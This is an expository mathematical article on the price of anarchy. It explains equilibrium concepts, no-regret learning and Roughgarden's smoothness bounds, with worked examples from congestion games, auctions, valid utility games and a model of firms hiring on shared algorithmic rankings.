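# Smoothness bounds on the price of anarchy, and type-dependent smoothness for players who differ

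## What does the price of anarchy measure, and why ask for more than Nash equilibrium?

The price of anarchy measures how much a group loses when its members each act in their own interest. It is the cost of the worst outcome that self-interested play can settle into, divided by the cost of the best outcome a central planner could arrange. The measure applies to drivers choosing routes through a city, firms choosing where to open branches and bidders in an auction, and researchers have proved that the ratio is small in many such settings. Many of those proofs use a technique called smoothness, which the computer scientist Tim Roughgarden formulated in 2009. The resulting bounds hold even for players who have not reached a Nash equilibrium and may never reach one. Later versions also cover players with different aims, such as bidders who differ in how much they mind paying.

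### The ratio and where it came from

A game has $k$ players, and each player $i$ has a set of strategies $S_i$ and a cost function $C_i$. A strategy profile, or outcome, is a list $s = (s_1, \dots, s_k)$ with one strategy for each player. Player $i$'s cost $C_i(s)$ depends on the whole profile, not only on $i$'s own strategy. The social cost is the sum of the players' costs, $C(s) = \sum_i C_i(s)$.

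Write $(s_i', s_{-i})$ for the profile in which player $i$ switches to $s_i'$ while everyone else stays put. A profile $s$ is a pure Nash equilibrium if no such switch helps the player who makes it:

$$C_i(s) \le C_i(s_i', s_{-i}) \quad \text{for every player } i \text{ and every } s_i' \in S_i.$$

"Pure" means that nobody randomises.

Roughgarden (2016), in the lecture *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, illustrated the loss with two drivers who share a small network. The northern route starts with a road that costs each driver $2x$ when $x$ drivers use it, followed by a road that always costs 12. The southern route starts with a road that always costs 5, followed by one that costs each driver $5x$. A zero-cost shortcut runs from the northern midpoint to the southern one. The best plan sends one driver each way, at a cost of 14 in the north and 10 in the south, for a total of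 24. But the northern driver can reduce their cost to $2 + 10 = 12$ by taking the shortcut. The shortcut is each driver's lowest-cost choice whatever the other does, so in the only equilibrium both take it, at a cost of $4 + 10 = 14$ each and 28 in total.

The price of anarchy of a game is the social cost of its worst equilibrium divided by the lowest social cost of any outcome. Here it is $28/24 = 7/6$. Because the definition uses the worst equilibrium, the analyst doesn't need to predict which one the players will reach. The price of anarchy of a class of games is the largest price of anarchy of any game in the class.

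Some games come with payoffs to maximise instead of costs to minimise, and for those the literature disagrees about which number goes on top. Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, divides the welfare at equilibrium by the optimal welfare, so that a guarantee of half the optimum becomes a price of anarchy of 1/2. All ratios below put the optimum on top in such cases, which turns the 1/2 into a 2. Then 1 always means no loss and a bigger number is always worse. (A lower bound on the fraction becomes an upper bound on the ratio.)

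Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (1999) introduced the measure in *Worst-case Equilibria*, where they asked how much performance the internet loses because no authority directs its traffic. Computer scientists already had ratios for what an algorithm loses by not knowing the future and by having limited computing time. The new ratio would measure the loss from a lack of coordination. Earlier work on networks had compared the optimum with the best Nash equilibrium, which is sensible if somebody can steer the players there. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou used the worst equilibrium and called the result the "coordination ratio". The current name, "price of anarchy", appears in the abstract of the journal version (Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou, 2009).

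Their test case was a set of $m$ parallel links between two points, with agents who each send some traffic down one link and whose cost is the total load on that link. The social cost is the expected load on the busiest link, rather than a sum over agents. With two identical links and two agents who each have one unit of traffic, a planner would separate the agents, for a maximum load of 1. If each agent instead picks a link by flipping a fair coin, neither can gain by favouring a link, so this too is an equilibrium. The agents collide half the time, so the expected maximum load is 3/2. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou proved that 3/2 is the worst possible ratio to the optimum for two identical links, however many agents there are. For larger $m$, they left a gap between their upper and lower bounds. *Tight bounds for worst-case equilibria* (Czumaj and Vöcking, 2002) closed it by showing that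 the worst-case ratio grows in proportion to $\log m / \log\log\log m$ when the links may differ in speed.

Roughgarden and Éva Tardos showed in 2000 that the price of anarchy can stay bounded as networks grow. In a road network of any size, total travel time at equilibrium is at most 4/3 of the optimum if each driver is a negligible part of the traffic and the delay on each road is a constant plus a multiple of its load. Both papers shared the 2012 Gödel Prize with a third, on mechanism design. EATCS's *The Gödel Prize 2012* (2012) describes the price of anarchy as the first quantitative measure of how inefficient equilibria are.

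The price of anarchy depends on which equilibria we count. If the two coin-flipping agents instead use different links, they are at a pure equilibrium and lose nothing. The loss of 3/2 appears only if we include randomised equilibria.

### Why pure Nash equilibrium is not enough

A bound on the price of anarchy is informative only if the players reach the kind of equilibrium it covers. There are several reasons to doubt that they will reach a pure Nash equilibrium.

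First, a game may have no pure Nash equilibrium. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, every outcome leaves at least one player who lost or drew and would do better by switching. The same can happen in more practical games. Roughgarden (2013), in *Algorithmic Game Theory*, notes that a routing game whose players control different amounts of traffic can lack a pure equilibrium even with two players and quadratic costs.

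Even when a pure equilibrium exists, players may take very long to reach it. In a congestion game, each player picks a set of resources, such as the roads along a route, and the cost of a resource depends on how many players use it. Robert Rosenthal proved in 1973 that such games always have a pure equilibrium. His proof uses a potential, which is a function of the profile. When one player switches, the potential changes by exactly as much as that player's cost, so nobody has a profitable switch at the profile with the lowest potential. Each profitable switch lowers the potential, so players who keep making them must eventually stop, but in some congestion games they need exponentially many steps. A fast algorithm for finding a pure equilibrium of a congestion game is also unlikely to exist, because the problem is PLS-complete. This means that a fast algorithm for it would yield one for every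 problem of finding a solution that no local change improves.

The players may also fail to agree on which equilibrium to play. If they aim for different ones, their combined strategies may not form an equilibrium.

Randomising removes the first of these worries but not the others. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games*, let players choose probability distributions over their strategies and proved that every finite game then has an equilibrium. Computing a mixed equilibrium appears to be intractable even for two players. *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) also undermines the usual reply that real players will reach an equilibrium in time. It gives a two-player game with three strategies each in which no rule of adjustment converges to the set of Nash equilibria from every starting point. The result covers continuous,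 deterministic rules under which players who are at an equilibrium stay there.

That result does not apply to rules that involve chance, and the game it uses is a degenerate one whose equilibria form a closed loop. For every nondegenerate game, Milionis and colleagues also construct a rule that does converge. But their rule leads players straight to an equilibrium that someone has to compute beforehand, so it does not let them skip the hard computation by adjusting as they go.

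### Mixed, correlated and coarse correlated equilibrium

The way out is to ask less of the players. Let $\sigma$ be a probability distribution over strategy profiles. It is a mixed Nash equilibrium if the players randomise independently, so that $\sigma$ is a product of one distribution per player, and if

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \sigma}[C_i(s)] \le \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \sigma}[C_i(s_i', s_{-i})] \quad \text{for every } i \text{ and every } s_i' \in S_i.$$

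Checking fixed alternatives $s_i'$ is enough, since a randomised alternative can't do better than the best fixed one it mixes. A pure equilibrium is the special case in which each player puts probability 1 on a single strategy.

A correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, drops independence. Picture a mediator who draws a profile $s$ from a publicly known $\sigma$ and privately recommends to each player its own part, $s_i$. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if following the recommendation is always best for a player who has heard it and expects the others to follow theirs:

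$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \sigma}[C_i(s) \mid s_i] \le \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \sigma}[C_i(s_i', s_{-i}) \mid s_i] \quad \text{for every } i, s_i \text{ and } s_i'.$$

A traffic light does this. Suppose a driver who crosses alone gains 1, a driver who waits gets 0, and two drivers who cross together lose 5 each. The light turns green for one driver, chosen at random, and red for the other. A driver who sees green knows the other has red, so crossing is better than waiting. A driver who sees red expects the other to cross, so waiting is better than crashing. Drivers who randomized independently could not produce this pattern, because if each sometimes crossed, they would sometimes cross together.

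Every mixed Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium. Because the players randomise independently, player $i$ learns nothing about the others' choices from hearing $s_i$, and at a mixed equilibrium player $i$ uses only strategies that already have the lowest expected cost against the others' mixed strategies.

For a coarse correlated equilibrium, $\sigma$ may again be any distribution, but the condition goes back to the unconditional one:

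$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \sigma}[C_i(s)] \le \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \sigma}[C_i(s_i', s_{-i})] \quad \text{for every } i \text{ and every } s_i' \in S_i.$$

This is the inequality for mixed equilibria without the requirement that players randomize independently. In terms of the mediator, the player must decide whether to follow the recommendation before hearing it, and the only alternative is to commit to one fixed strategy. Every correlated equilibrium satisfies this inequality, because a player who would not deviate after any particular recommendation has no reason to deviate before hearing one. NTUA's course slides *Dynamics and Equilibria* (2026) show this in two lines by multiplying each conditional inequality by the probability of the recommendation $s_i$ and adding the results.

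So each set of equilibria contains the one before it, in the order pure Nash, mixed Nash, correlated and coarse correlated. The last two are also easy to compute, because their conditions are linear inequalities in the probabilities that make up $\sigma$, so linear programming can find a solution.

### Four players and six resources

Roughgarden gives a small game in which all four concepts differ. Four players each choose one of six resources, numbered 0 to 5, and each player's cost is the number of players on their chosen resource.

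The pure Nash equilibria are the profiles in which all four players choose different resources. (If two players share a resource, some other resource is empty, and either of them could lower their cost by moving to it.) There are 15 ways to choose the four resources and 24 ways to assign the players to them, which gives 360 equilibria. Each player's cost is 1, the lowest possible, so the social cost of 4 is optimal and the price of anarchy for pure equilibria is exactly 1. This doesn't explain how four strangers would settle on one of the 360 equilibria without communicating.

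Now suppose each player picks a resource uniformly at random. A player's expected cost is 1 for itself plus 1/6 for each of the three others, or 3/2. Switching to any fixed resource would give the same expected cost, so this is a mixed Nash equilibrium.

A uniform draw from the outcomes in which two players share a resource and the other two each use a separate one is a correlated equilibrium but not a mixed Nash equilibrium. Each player is in the sharing pair half the time, so their expected cost is $\tfrac12 \cdot 2 + \tfrac12 \cdot 1 = 3/2$. Suppose the mediator recommends resource 0 to a player. The expected number of other players on that resource is $\tfrac12$, which leaves an expected $2\tfrac12$ spread evenly over the other five resources, or $\tfrac12$ on each. Moving would therefore also have an expected cost of $1 + \tfrac12 = 3/2$, so the player can't gain by it. The equilibrium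 is not mixed because the players' choices are not independent. Four players choosing independently with the same probabilities would sometimes all choose the same resource, which never happens in this draw.

Finally, suppose we keep only the outcomes in which the three occupied resources are $\{0, 2, 4\}$ or $\{1, 3, 5\}$. The expected cost is still 3/2. If a player commits in advance to resource 1, half the time the odd-numbered resources are in use and the player shares resource 1 with one other player on average, for an expected cost of 2. The other half of the time no one else is on resource 1, and the cost is 1. The average is 3/2, so the distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium. It is not a correlated equilibrium, because a player told to use resource 0 can infer that all the odd-numbered resources are empty and would move to resource 1, for a cost of 1 instead of an expected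 3/2.

No other equilibrium of this game is worse. In any coarse correlated equilibrium, a player's cost is at most what it would have been on each of the six fixed resources, so it is at most the average of those six costs, which is $1 + 3/6 = 3/2$ no matter what the other three players do. The price of anarchy is therefore 3/2 for all three of the larger sets.

### Regret

Coarse correlated equilibrium may look like an odd thing to care about, as few games come with a mediator. Its importance comes from repeated play. Suppose that the players meet for $T$ rounds and produce the profiles $s^1, \dots, s^T$. Player $i$'s regret is the gap between what it paid on average and what its best single strategy would have cost, with the others' moves held as they were:

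$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} C_i(s^t) \;-\; \min_{s_i' \in S_i} \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} C_i(s_i', s_{-i}^t).$$

Simple algorithms push regret towards zero whatever the other players do. Multiplicative weights, for example, keeps one weight per strategy and shrinks the weights of strategies that turn out to be costly. With $n$ strategies and costs between 0 and 1, on the order of $(\ln n)/\varepsilon^2$ rounds are enough to bring expected regret down to $\varepsilon$. A player only needs to know what each of its own strategies would have cost in each round, not the other players' costs or aims.

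Let $\sigma$ be the distribution that picks one of the $T$ rounds at random and returns the profile played in it. The first term of the regret is then the left side of the coarse correlated inequality, and the second term is the smallest value of the right side over all $s_i'$. So every player has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ exactly when $\sigma$ is a coarse correlated equilibrium up to an error of $\varepsilon$. Under a stricter standard, a player also asks whether it should have played $b$ every time it played $a$. *Learning (Coarse)-Correlated Equilibria in General-Sum Games* (Barakat, 2025) proves that this standard leads in the same way to correlated equilibria.

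The record of play converges, but play itself need not. The four players above could cycle forever through the 72 outcomes of the last example, changing outcome every round, and each would have zero regret at the end of every full cycle.

Moving to a larger set of equilibria can raise the price of anarchy but never lower it, because the larger set still contains the worst member of the smaller one. In the six-resource game, the price of anarchy rises from 1 to 3/2. Researchers at first proved bounds for each equilibrium concept separately. George Christodoulou and Koutsoupias reached correlated equilibria in 2005. Avrim Blum, MohammadTaghi Hajiaghayi, Katrina Ligett and Aaron Roth bounded the inefficiency of no-regret play in 2008, under the name "price of total anarchy". Roughgarden's theorem of 2009 made many of these separate proofs unnecessary. It shows that if the proof of a bound for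 pure equilibria has a certain form, the same bound holds for all four concepts.

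## What is a smoothness inequality, and how does it bound the loss at equilibrium?

Take two outcomes of the same game, $s$ and $s^*$. Think of $s$ as what the players are doing now and of $s^*$ as what a planner would like them to do. Let player 1 alone switch to its part of the plan while everyone else stays at $s$, and write down what player 1 then pays. Put player 1 back, do the same with player 2, and carry on through all $k$ players. A smoothness inequality is an upper limit on the total of these $k$ costs. Roughgarden calls a game $(\lambda, \mu)$-smooth if, for every two outcomes $s$ and $s^*$,

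$$\sum_{i=1}^k C_i(s_i^*, s_{-i}) \;\le\; \lambda \cdot C(s^*) + \mu \cdot C(s).$$

The left side adds up one player's cost from each of $k$ different outcomes, so it is not the social cost of any single outcome. In the two-driver network with the shortcut, let $s$ be the equilibrium, where both drivers take the shortcut, and let $s^*$ be the plan that sends the first driver north and the second south. If only the first driver moves to the northern route, they still share its first road with the second driver, and their cost is $4 + 12 = 16$. If only the second driver moves to the southern route, their cost is $5 + 10 = 15$. The left side is therefore $16 + 15 = 31$.

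If players never affected one another, a player who switched to $s_i^*$ would have the same cost as in $s^*$. The left side of the inequality would then equal $C(s^*)$, and the game would be $(1, 0)$-smooth. In a congestion game, the other players can raise the cost of switching to $s_i^*$ alone, and $\lambda$ and $\mu$ limit how high that cost can get.

### The three-line proof

Suppose a game is $(\lambda, \mu)$-smooth with $\lambda > 0$ and $\mu < 1$. Let $s$ be a pure Nash equilibrium and $s^*$ an optimal outcome. Then

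$$\begin{aligned}
C(s) &= \sum_{i=1}^k C_i(s) \\
&\le \sum_{i=1}^k C_i(s_i^*, s_{-i}) \\
&\le \lambda \cdot C(s^*) + \mu \cdot C(s).
\end{aligned}$$

The first line is the definition of social cost. The second applies the equilibrium condition once to each player, with $s_i^*$ as the switch that the player could make but doesn't want to. The third is smoothness. Moving $\mu \cdot C(s)$ to the left and dividing by $1 - \mu$ gives

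$$C(s) \le \frac{\lambda}{1-\mu} \cdot C(s^*),$$

so the price of anarchy for pure equilibria is at most $\lambda/(1-\mu)$.

Only the second line uses the fact that $s$ is an equilibrium, and it uses just $k$ inequalities, one per player. The third line holds for every outcome $s$, equilibrium or not, which is more than a bound on pure equilibria requires. To bound only pure equilibria, one could prove the third line for those alone, or choose a different set of switches for each equilibrium to get stronger inequalities. A smoothness proof allows neither, but its third line still holds when the players are not at an equilibrium.

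This also explains how researchers could prove good bounds on the price of anarchy of pure equilibria for some classes of games in which a pure equilibrium need not exist, such as congestion games whose players control different amounts of traffic. According to Roughgarden, the proofs were smoothness arguments, which are not specific to pure equilibria. If a game has a pure equilibrium, the bound covers it as a special case.

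A game is usually smooth for many pairs $(\lambda, \mu)$, and a smaller $\lambda$ tends to require a larger $\mu$. The robust price of anarchy is the best bound that any of the pairs gives:

$$\inf\left\{\frac{\lambda}{1-\mu} \;:\; \mu < 1 \text{ and the game is } (\lambda,\mu)\text{-smooth}\right\}.$$

### Congestion games with affine costs

All the work in a smoothness proof goes into finding $\lambda$ and $\mu$. The standard example is a congestion game in which the cost of each resource $e$ is affine, which means that each user pays $a_e x + b_e$ when $x$ players use it, with $a_e, b_e \ge 0$. Every such game is $(5/3, 1/3)$-smooth, so its price of anarchy is at most

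$$\frac{5/3}{1 - 1/3} = \frac52.$$

The proof rests on an inequality about whole numbers that Christodoulou and Koutsoupias (2005), in *The Price of Anarchy of Finite Congestion Games*, stated as a lemma. For all nonnegative integers $y$ and $z$,

$$y(z+1) \le \tfrac53 y^2 + \tfrac13 z^2.$$

To check it, multiply by 3 and move everything to one side. The claim becomes $z^2 - 3yz + 5y^2 - 3y \ge 0$.

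- For $y = 0$ the left side is $z^2$.
- For $y = 1$ it is $z^2 - 3z + 2 = (z-1)(z-2)$, which is negative only strictly between 1 and 2, where there are no integers.
- For $y \ge 2$ it is smallest at $z = 3y/2$, where it equals $y(\tfrac{11}{4}y - 3)$, and this is positive.

The lemma's inequality can fail when $y$ and $z$ are not both whole numbers. At $y = 1$ and $z = 1.5$, for example, the left side is 2.5 and the right side is about 2.42.

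Now take any two outcomes $s$ and $s^*$, and let $x_e$ and $x_e^*$ be the number of players on resource $e$ in each. Since each of the $x_e$ users of a resource pays $a_e x_e + b_e$, the social cost is $C(s) = \sum_e (a_e x_e + b_e)\,x_e$. When player $i$ alone switches to $s_i^*$, each resource it then uses has at most $x_e + 1$ players, namely those who were there already and player $i$. Resource $e$ belongs to $s_i^*$ for exactly $x_e^*$ of the players, so it contributes to the sum that many times:

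$$\sum_{i=1}^k C_i(s_i^*, s_{-i}) \le \sum_e \big(a_e(x_e + 1) + b_e\big)\,x_e^*.$$

Apply the lemma to each resource with $y = x_e^*$ and $z = x_e$, and multiply it by $a_e$. The constant terms only help, because $b_e x_e^* \le \tfrac53 b_e x_e^*$. The right side is then at most

$$\tfrac53 \sum_e (a_e x_e^* + b_e)\,x_e^* + \tfrac13 \sum_e (a_e x_e + b_e)\,x_e = \tfrac53\, C(s^*) + \tfrac13\, C(s),$$

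which is the smoothness inequality.

Christodoulou and Koutsoupias proved the 5/2 bound by these steps four years before Roughgarden named the method, and another team presented the same bound at the same conference. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias wrote out the argument for resources whose cost equals their load and left the constants $b_e$ to a fuller version. Sakos (2025) includes the constants in *Lecture 15—Price of Anarchy*. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias set out to bound the loss at pure equilibria, but their lemma holds for any pair of loads, so the last step of their proof doesn't depend on the players being at a pure equilibrium.

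Every affine congestion game is also $(3/2, 1/2)$-smooth, which gives a bound of 3, and $(2, 1/4)$-smooth, which gives 8/3. The pair $(5/3, 1/3)$ lies between these two and gives a tighter bound than either.

The 4/3 bound of Roughgarden and Tardos, for drivers who are each a negligible part of the traffic, is lower than 5/2 because its proof doesn't need the "+1" in the lemma. The "+1" is there because a driver who controls a whole unit of traffic adds that unit to any road she switches to, which makes the planner's route look worse to anyone who considers taking it alone. A negligible driver adds nothing to the load, so the proof needs only $yz \le y^2 + \tfrac14 z^2$, which holds for all real numbers because the right side minus the left is $(y - z/2)^2$. This makes the game $(1, 1/4)$-smooth, and the bound is $1/(1 - 1/4) = 4/3$.

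### A game that loses the full 5/2

In simple networks, the ratio is well below 5/2. Sakos gives an example in which $n$ drivers, with $n$ even, each choose between a road whose cost to each user is the number of drivers on it and a road whose cost is always $n$. In the worst equilibrium, all of them take the first road, for a total cost of $n^2$. An even split has the lowest total cost, $\tfrac34 n^2$, so the ratio is 4/3.

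A game with three players and six resources reaches 5/2. Number the players 0, 1 and 2, and call the resources $u_0, u_1, u_2$ and $v_0, v_1, v_2$. Each resource costs each of its users $x/2$ when $x$ players use it. Player $i$ has two strategies, a small one and a large one, with the indices wrapping round from 2 to 0:

$$\{u_i, v_i\} \quad\text{and}\quad \{u_{i+1}, v_{i+1}, v_{i+2}\}.$$

If everyone plays small, each resource has one user. Each player's cost is $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 = 1$, so the social cost is 3, the optimum.

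If everyone plays large, each $u$ has one user and each $v$ has two, so each player pays $\tfrac12 + 1 + 1 = \tfrac52$ and the social cost is 7.5. If player 0 switched to $\{u_0, v_0\}$, it would share $u_0$ with player 2 and pay 1 there, and share $v_0$ with both other players and pay $\tfrac32$ there. The total is still $\tfrac52$, so by symmetry no player gains by switching, and the outcome is an equilibrium. The ratio is $7.5/3 = 5/2$, so no smaller bound can hold for all affine congestion games.

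The smoothness inequality holds with equality in this game. With $s$ as the bad equilibrium and $s^*$ as the optimum, the left side is $3 \cdot \tfrac52 = 7.5$, and the right side is $\tfrac53 \cdot 3 + \tfrac13 \cdot 7.5 = 7.5$. The two sides are equal because the lemma holds with equality on every resource, as it does whenever $y = 1$ and $z$ is 1 or 2. Every resource has one user in the optimum, so $y = 1$. In the bad equilibrium, each $u$ has one user and each $v$ has two, so $z$ is 1 or 2.

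The optimum is also an equilibrium, because a player who switched to the large strategy would share all three of its resources and have a cost of 3 instead of 1. The game therefore doesn't force the players into the bad equilibrium, but once they are all in it, none of them can lower their cost by switching alone. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias built the original version of this example, in which costs are twice as high, so each player's cost is 5 in the bad equilibrium and 2 in the optimum. Their construction works for three or more players. With two players, the worst ratio is exactly 2.

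### Payoffs instead of costs

In many games the players have payoffs $\Pi_i(s)$ to maximise, and the planner wants high welfare $W(s)$. Such a game is $(\lambda, \mu)$-smooth if, for every two outcomes,

$$\sum_{i=1}^k \Pi_i(s_i^*, s_{-i}) \;\ge\; \lambda \cdot W(s^*) - \mu \cdot W(s).$$

The inequality now guarantees that players who switch to the plan one at a time earn enough between them. The proof has the same shape as before. At a pure equilibrium $s$,

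$$W(s) \ge \sum_i \Pi_i(s) \ge \sum_i \Pi_i(s_i^*, s_{-i}) \ge \lambda \cdot W(s^*) - \mu \cdot W(s).$$

Adding $\mu \cdot W(s)$ to both sides gives $(1+\mu)\,W(s) \ge \lambda\, W(s^*)$, so the price of anarchy is at most $(1+\mu)/\lambda$. Because $\mu$ enters with the opposite sign, $\mu$ no longer has to be below 1. The robust price of anarchy is the smallest value of $(1+\mu)/\lambda$ over all valid pairs $(\lambda, \mu)$.

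The chain starts with "$\ge$", where the proof for costs started with "$=$", because welfare only has to be at least the sum of the payoffs. Likewise, the social cost in a cost game only has to be at most the sum of the players' costs. Every conclusion Roughgarden draws from smoothness still holds under these weaker conditions. They are useful when someone outside the game also gains from what the players do, such as the customers of competing shops or the seller in an auction.

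The condition on $s^*$ can also be relaxed without weakening the bound. The definition requires the inequality for every pair of outcomes, but the proof only compares $s$ with an optimal outcome, so the inequality need only hold for one optimal $s^*$ and every $s$. The analyst may choose whichever optimal $s^*$ suits the proof, provided the choice does not depend on $s$.

An auction of a single item shows why this freedom matters. Bidder 1 values the item at 1 and bidder 2 values it at 2. The higher bidder wins and pays the other's bid, nobody bids above their value, and welfare is the winner's value. Suppose the current bids are 1 and 2/3, so bidder 1 wins and welfare is 1. Let $s^*$ be the bids 0 and 1/3, which are optimal because bidder 2 wins and welfare is 2. If bidder 1 alone switches to 0, they lose to the bid of 2/3, and if bidder 2 alone switches to 1/3, they lose to the bid of 1.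 Both payoffs are 0, but $(1,1)$-smoothness requires them to total at least $2 - 1 = 1$.

Now let $s^*$ have bidder 2 bid their full value of 2 instead. Bidder 2 then wins at a price of 1 and earns 1, which is enough to satisfy the inequality. The inequality also holds for any other permitted bids. If bidder 1 is winning with a bid of $b$, bidder 2 would earn $2 - b$ by switching, which is at least $2 - 1$ because bidder 1 never bids above their value. If bidder 2 is already winning, the inequality requires only a total of at least 0. The same approach, with a carefully chosen set of optimal bids, also gives a bound of 2 for auctions that sell many items at once.

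### Valid utility games

*Nash Equilibria in Competitive Societies* (Vetta, 2002) introduced a large class of payoff games to which these bounds apply. In one example, firms choose where to open branches. There is a set $E$ of possible sites, each player $i$ picks an allowed set of sites $s_i$, and a function $V$ gives the social value of any set of open sites. If $U(s)$ is the set of all sites the players open, welfare is $W(s) = V(U(s))$. The function $V$ is submodular, or has diminishing returns, so a new branch adds at least as much value when few others are open as when many are. We also assume that opening more sites never lowers $V$.

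A valid utility game also requires that each player's payoff be at least the amount by which welfare would fall if that player opened nothing, and that the payoffs sum to at most $W(s)$. The second condition lets welfare exceed the sum of payoffs, so it can include the customers' gains.

Every such game is $(1,1)$-smooth. To see why, start with all the sites open in $s$ and add the players' sites from $s^*$ one player at a time. Let $Z_i$ be the set after the first $i$ players have added theirs, so that $Z_0 = U(s)$. If player $i$ alone switches from $s_i$ to $s_i^*$, its payoff is at least the value that $s_i^*$ adds to the other players' sites. Those sites are all contained in $Z_{i-1}$. Because returns diminish, $s_i^*$ adds at least as much to them as it adds to the larger set $Z_{i-1}$. Hence

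$$\sum_{i=1}^k \Pi_i(s_i^*, s_{-i}) \ge \sum_{i=1}^k \big[V(Z_i) - V(Z_{i-1})\big] = V(Z_k) - V(Z_0) \ge W(s^*) - W(s).$$

In the middle step, everything cancels except the first and last terms. The final step holds because $Z_k$ contains every site in $s^*$. With $\lambda = \mu = 1$, the price of anarchy is at most $(1+1)/1 = 2$, a bound that Vetta had proved for pure and mixed equilibria.

In a crowding game, the ratio of optimal to equilibrium welfare can be arbitrarily close to 2. There are $k$ players and $k$ resources. Resource 1 is worth $k$ in total, shared equally among its users, and every other resource is worth 1. Player 1 can use only resource 1, while each other player $i$ chooses between resource 1 and resource $i$. If everyone uses resource 1, each player gets 1. The players who can switch would also get 1 by switching, so this is an equilibrium, with welfare $k$. If the players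 spread out, resource 1 still yields $k$ and the others add $k - 1$, for a total of $2k - 1$. Crowding lowers welfare because a player who joins resource 1 takes a share from its other users without adding to the total. The ratio is $(2k - 1)/k$, which is $19/10$ with ten players and approaches 2 as $k$ grows.

### Firms that hire on the same advice

A recent addition to the $(1,1)$-smooth games concerns algorithmic monoculture, in which many organisations rely on the same algorithm for their decisions. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan modelled this in 2021 with firms that hire from one pool of applicants. They showed that an algorithm can be more accurate than each firm's own human evaluator, and the better choice for each firm whatever the others do, and yet leave the firms worse off on average than if all had used their evaluators. They left open how large the loss could be. Kleinberg,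 Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, proved that the price of anarchy is at most 2, for any number of firms and any number of sources of advice. (This Kleinberg is Robert.)

In the model, each candidate has the same value to every firm, but no firm knows that value. Each firm's strategy is its choice of a source of rankings. Some sources are private to one firm, while a shared source gives the same ranking to every firm that chooses it. The firms then take turns in a random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate on its list who is still available. A firm's payoff is the expected value of its hire. Welfare is the sum of the firms' payoffs, so it leaves out any harm to applicants whom every firm rejects for the same reason.

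The bound requires each source to be what Kleinberg and colleagues call stochastically consistent. This means that, for any two candidates and any fixed placement of the others, the source is at least as likely to rank the better one above the worse one as the reverse. Many standard models of noisy ranking meet this condition, including one that scores each candidate by true value plus independent Gaussian noise.

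The proof of smoothness compares two profiles $s$ and $s^*$ under the same order of firms. When a firm's turn comes in $s$, the candidate it hires in $s^*$ may still be available, or an earlier firm may already have hired that candidate. The candidates already taken are all hired in $s$, so they are worth at most $W(s)$ in total, and the available ones are worth at least $W(s^*) - W(s)$. If a firm whose candidate is available in $s$ switches alone to its source from $s^*$, it hires either that candidate or someone it ranks higher. If the higher-ranked candidate is worth at least as much on average, the switching firms earn at least $W(s^*) - W(s)$ in total, and the game is $(1,1)$-smooth.

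The proof needs consistency for that last "if." Suppose the firm ends up with Ann, whom its ranking places above Bob, the candidate it hires in $s^*$. In $s^*$, Ann was gone by the firm's turn, so an earlier firm had hired her while Bob was still available. That firm's ranking must also have placed Ann above Bob. If both rankings are consistent, they are at least as likely to be right as wrong when they agree that Ann is better.

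The step can fail when competitors are inconsistent. Suppose a firm chooses last. In $s$, its competitors hire good candidates but always overlook the best one, leaving the best and the two worst. In $s^*$, they hire badly and leave the top three. The firm's hire from $s^*$ is then available in $s$ only if it is the best candidate. Even then, the firm's noisy ranking may have placed one of the two worst higher, and after the switch the firm would hire that person instead.

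The bound of 2 is nearly tight when there are many firms. In one example, $n$ firms hire from $2^n$ candidates. One candidate has value 1, another has value just under 1, and the rest have value 0. The firms can use either of two shared rankings. The first always puts the best candidate at the top and orders the others at random. The second puts the two valuable candidates at random positions in the top $n$. If every firm uses the second ranking, they work down the same list and hire both valuable candidates, so welfare is nearly 2. If every firm uses the first, the firm that goes first hires the best candidate and the others almost certainly hire candidates with value 0, so welfare is about 1. Every firm using the first ranking is still an equilibrium, because a firm that switches alone has about the same chance of a valuable hire, roughly $1/n$, and the valuable candidate it is most likely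 to hire is worth slightly less than the best one.

So the reassuring result depends heavily on the quality of the advice. If the sources can be arbitrary, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms, even when every firm has a strategy that is best whatever the others do. Between these extremes, Kleinberg and colleagues let the correct order of two candidates be as little as $1 - \delta$ times as likely as the wrong one, as it might be when a source is biased against some applicants. The price of anarchy is then at most

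$$1 + \frac{1}{(1-\delta)^2}.$$

This equals 2 when $\delta = 0$, about 2.23 when $\delta = 0.1$, and 5 when $\delta = 0.5$. At $\delta = 0.5$, a source may be twice as likely to rank two candidates incorrectly as correctly.

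## Why does the bound also cover players who are still learning?

The three-line proof for pure equilibria uses one fact about each player $i$, that switching to $s_i^*$ would not lower $i$'s cost. The same fact holds on average in a coarse correlated equilibrium, and it nearly holds over a long run of play in which everyone has low regret. Roughgarden used this to extend every smoothness bound to both settings with the same constant.

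### One fixed switch per player

Let $\sigma$ be a coarse correlated equilibrium of a $(\lambda, \mu)$-smooth game with $\mu < 1$, and let $s^*$ be an optimal outcome. With every expectation taken over a profile $s$ drawn from $\sigma$,

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}[C(s)] &= \sum_{i=1}^k \mathbb{E}[C_i(s)] \\
&\le \sum_{i=1}^k \mathbb{E}[C_i(s_i^*, s_{-i})] \\
&= \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^k C_i(s_i^*, s_{-i})\Big] \\
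&\le \mathbb{E}[\lambda \cdot C(s^*) + \mu \cdot C(s)] \\
&= \lambda \cdot C(s^*) + \mu \cdot \mathbb{E}[C(s)].
\end{aligned}$$

The first and third lines only exchange a sum and an expectation. The second applies the coarse correlated condition once to each player, with $s_i^*$ as the fixed alternative. The fourth applies smoothness to each profile that can be drawn from $\sigma$, which is valid because the smoothness inequality holds for every outcome. In the last line, $C(s^*)$ comes out of the expectation because it is a constant. Rearranging gives $\mathbb{E}[C(s)] \le \frac{\lambda}{1-\mu}\, C(s^*)$, which is the same bound as for pure equilibria.

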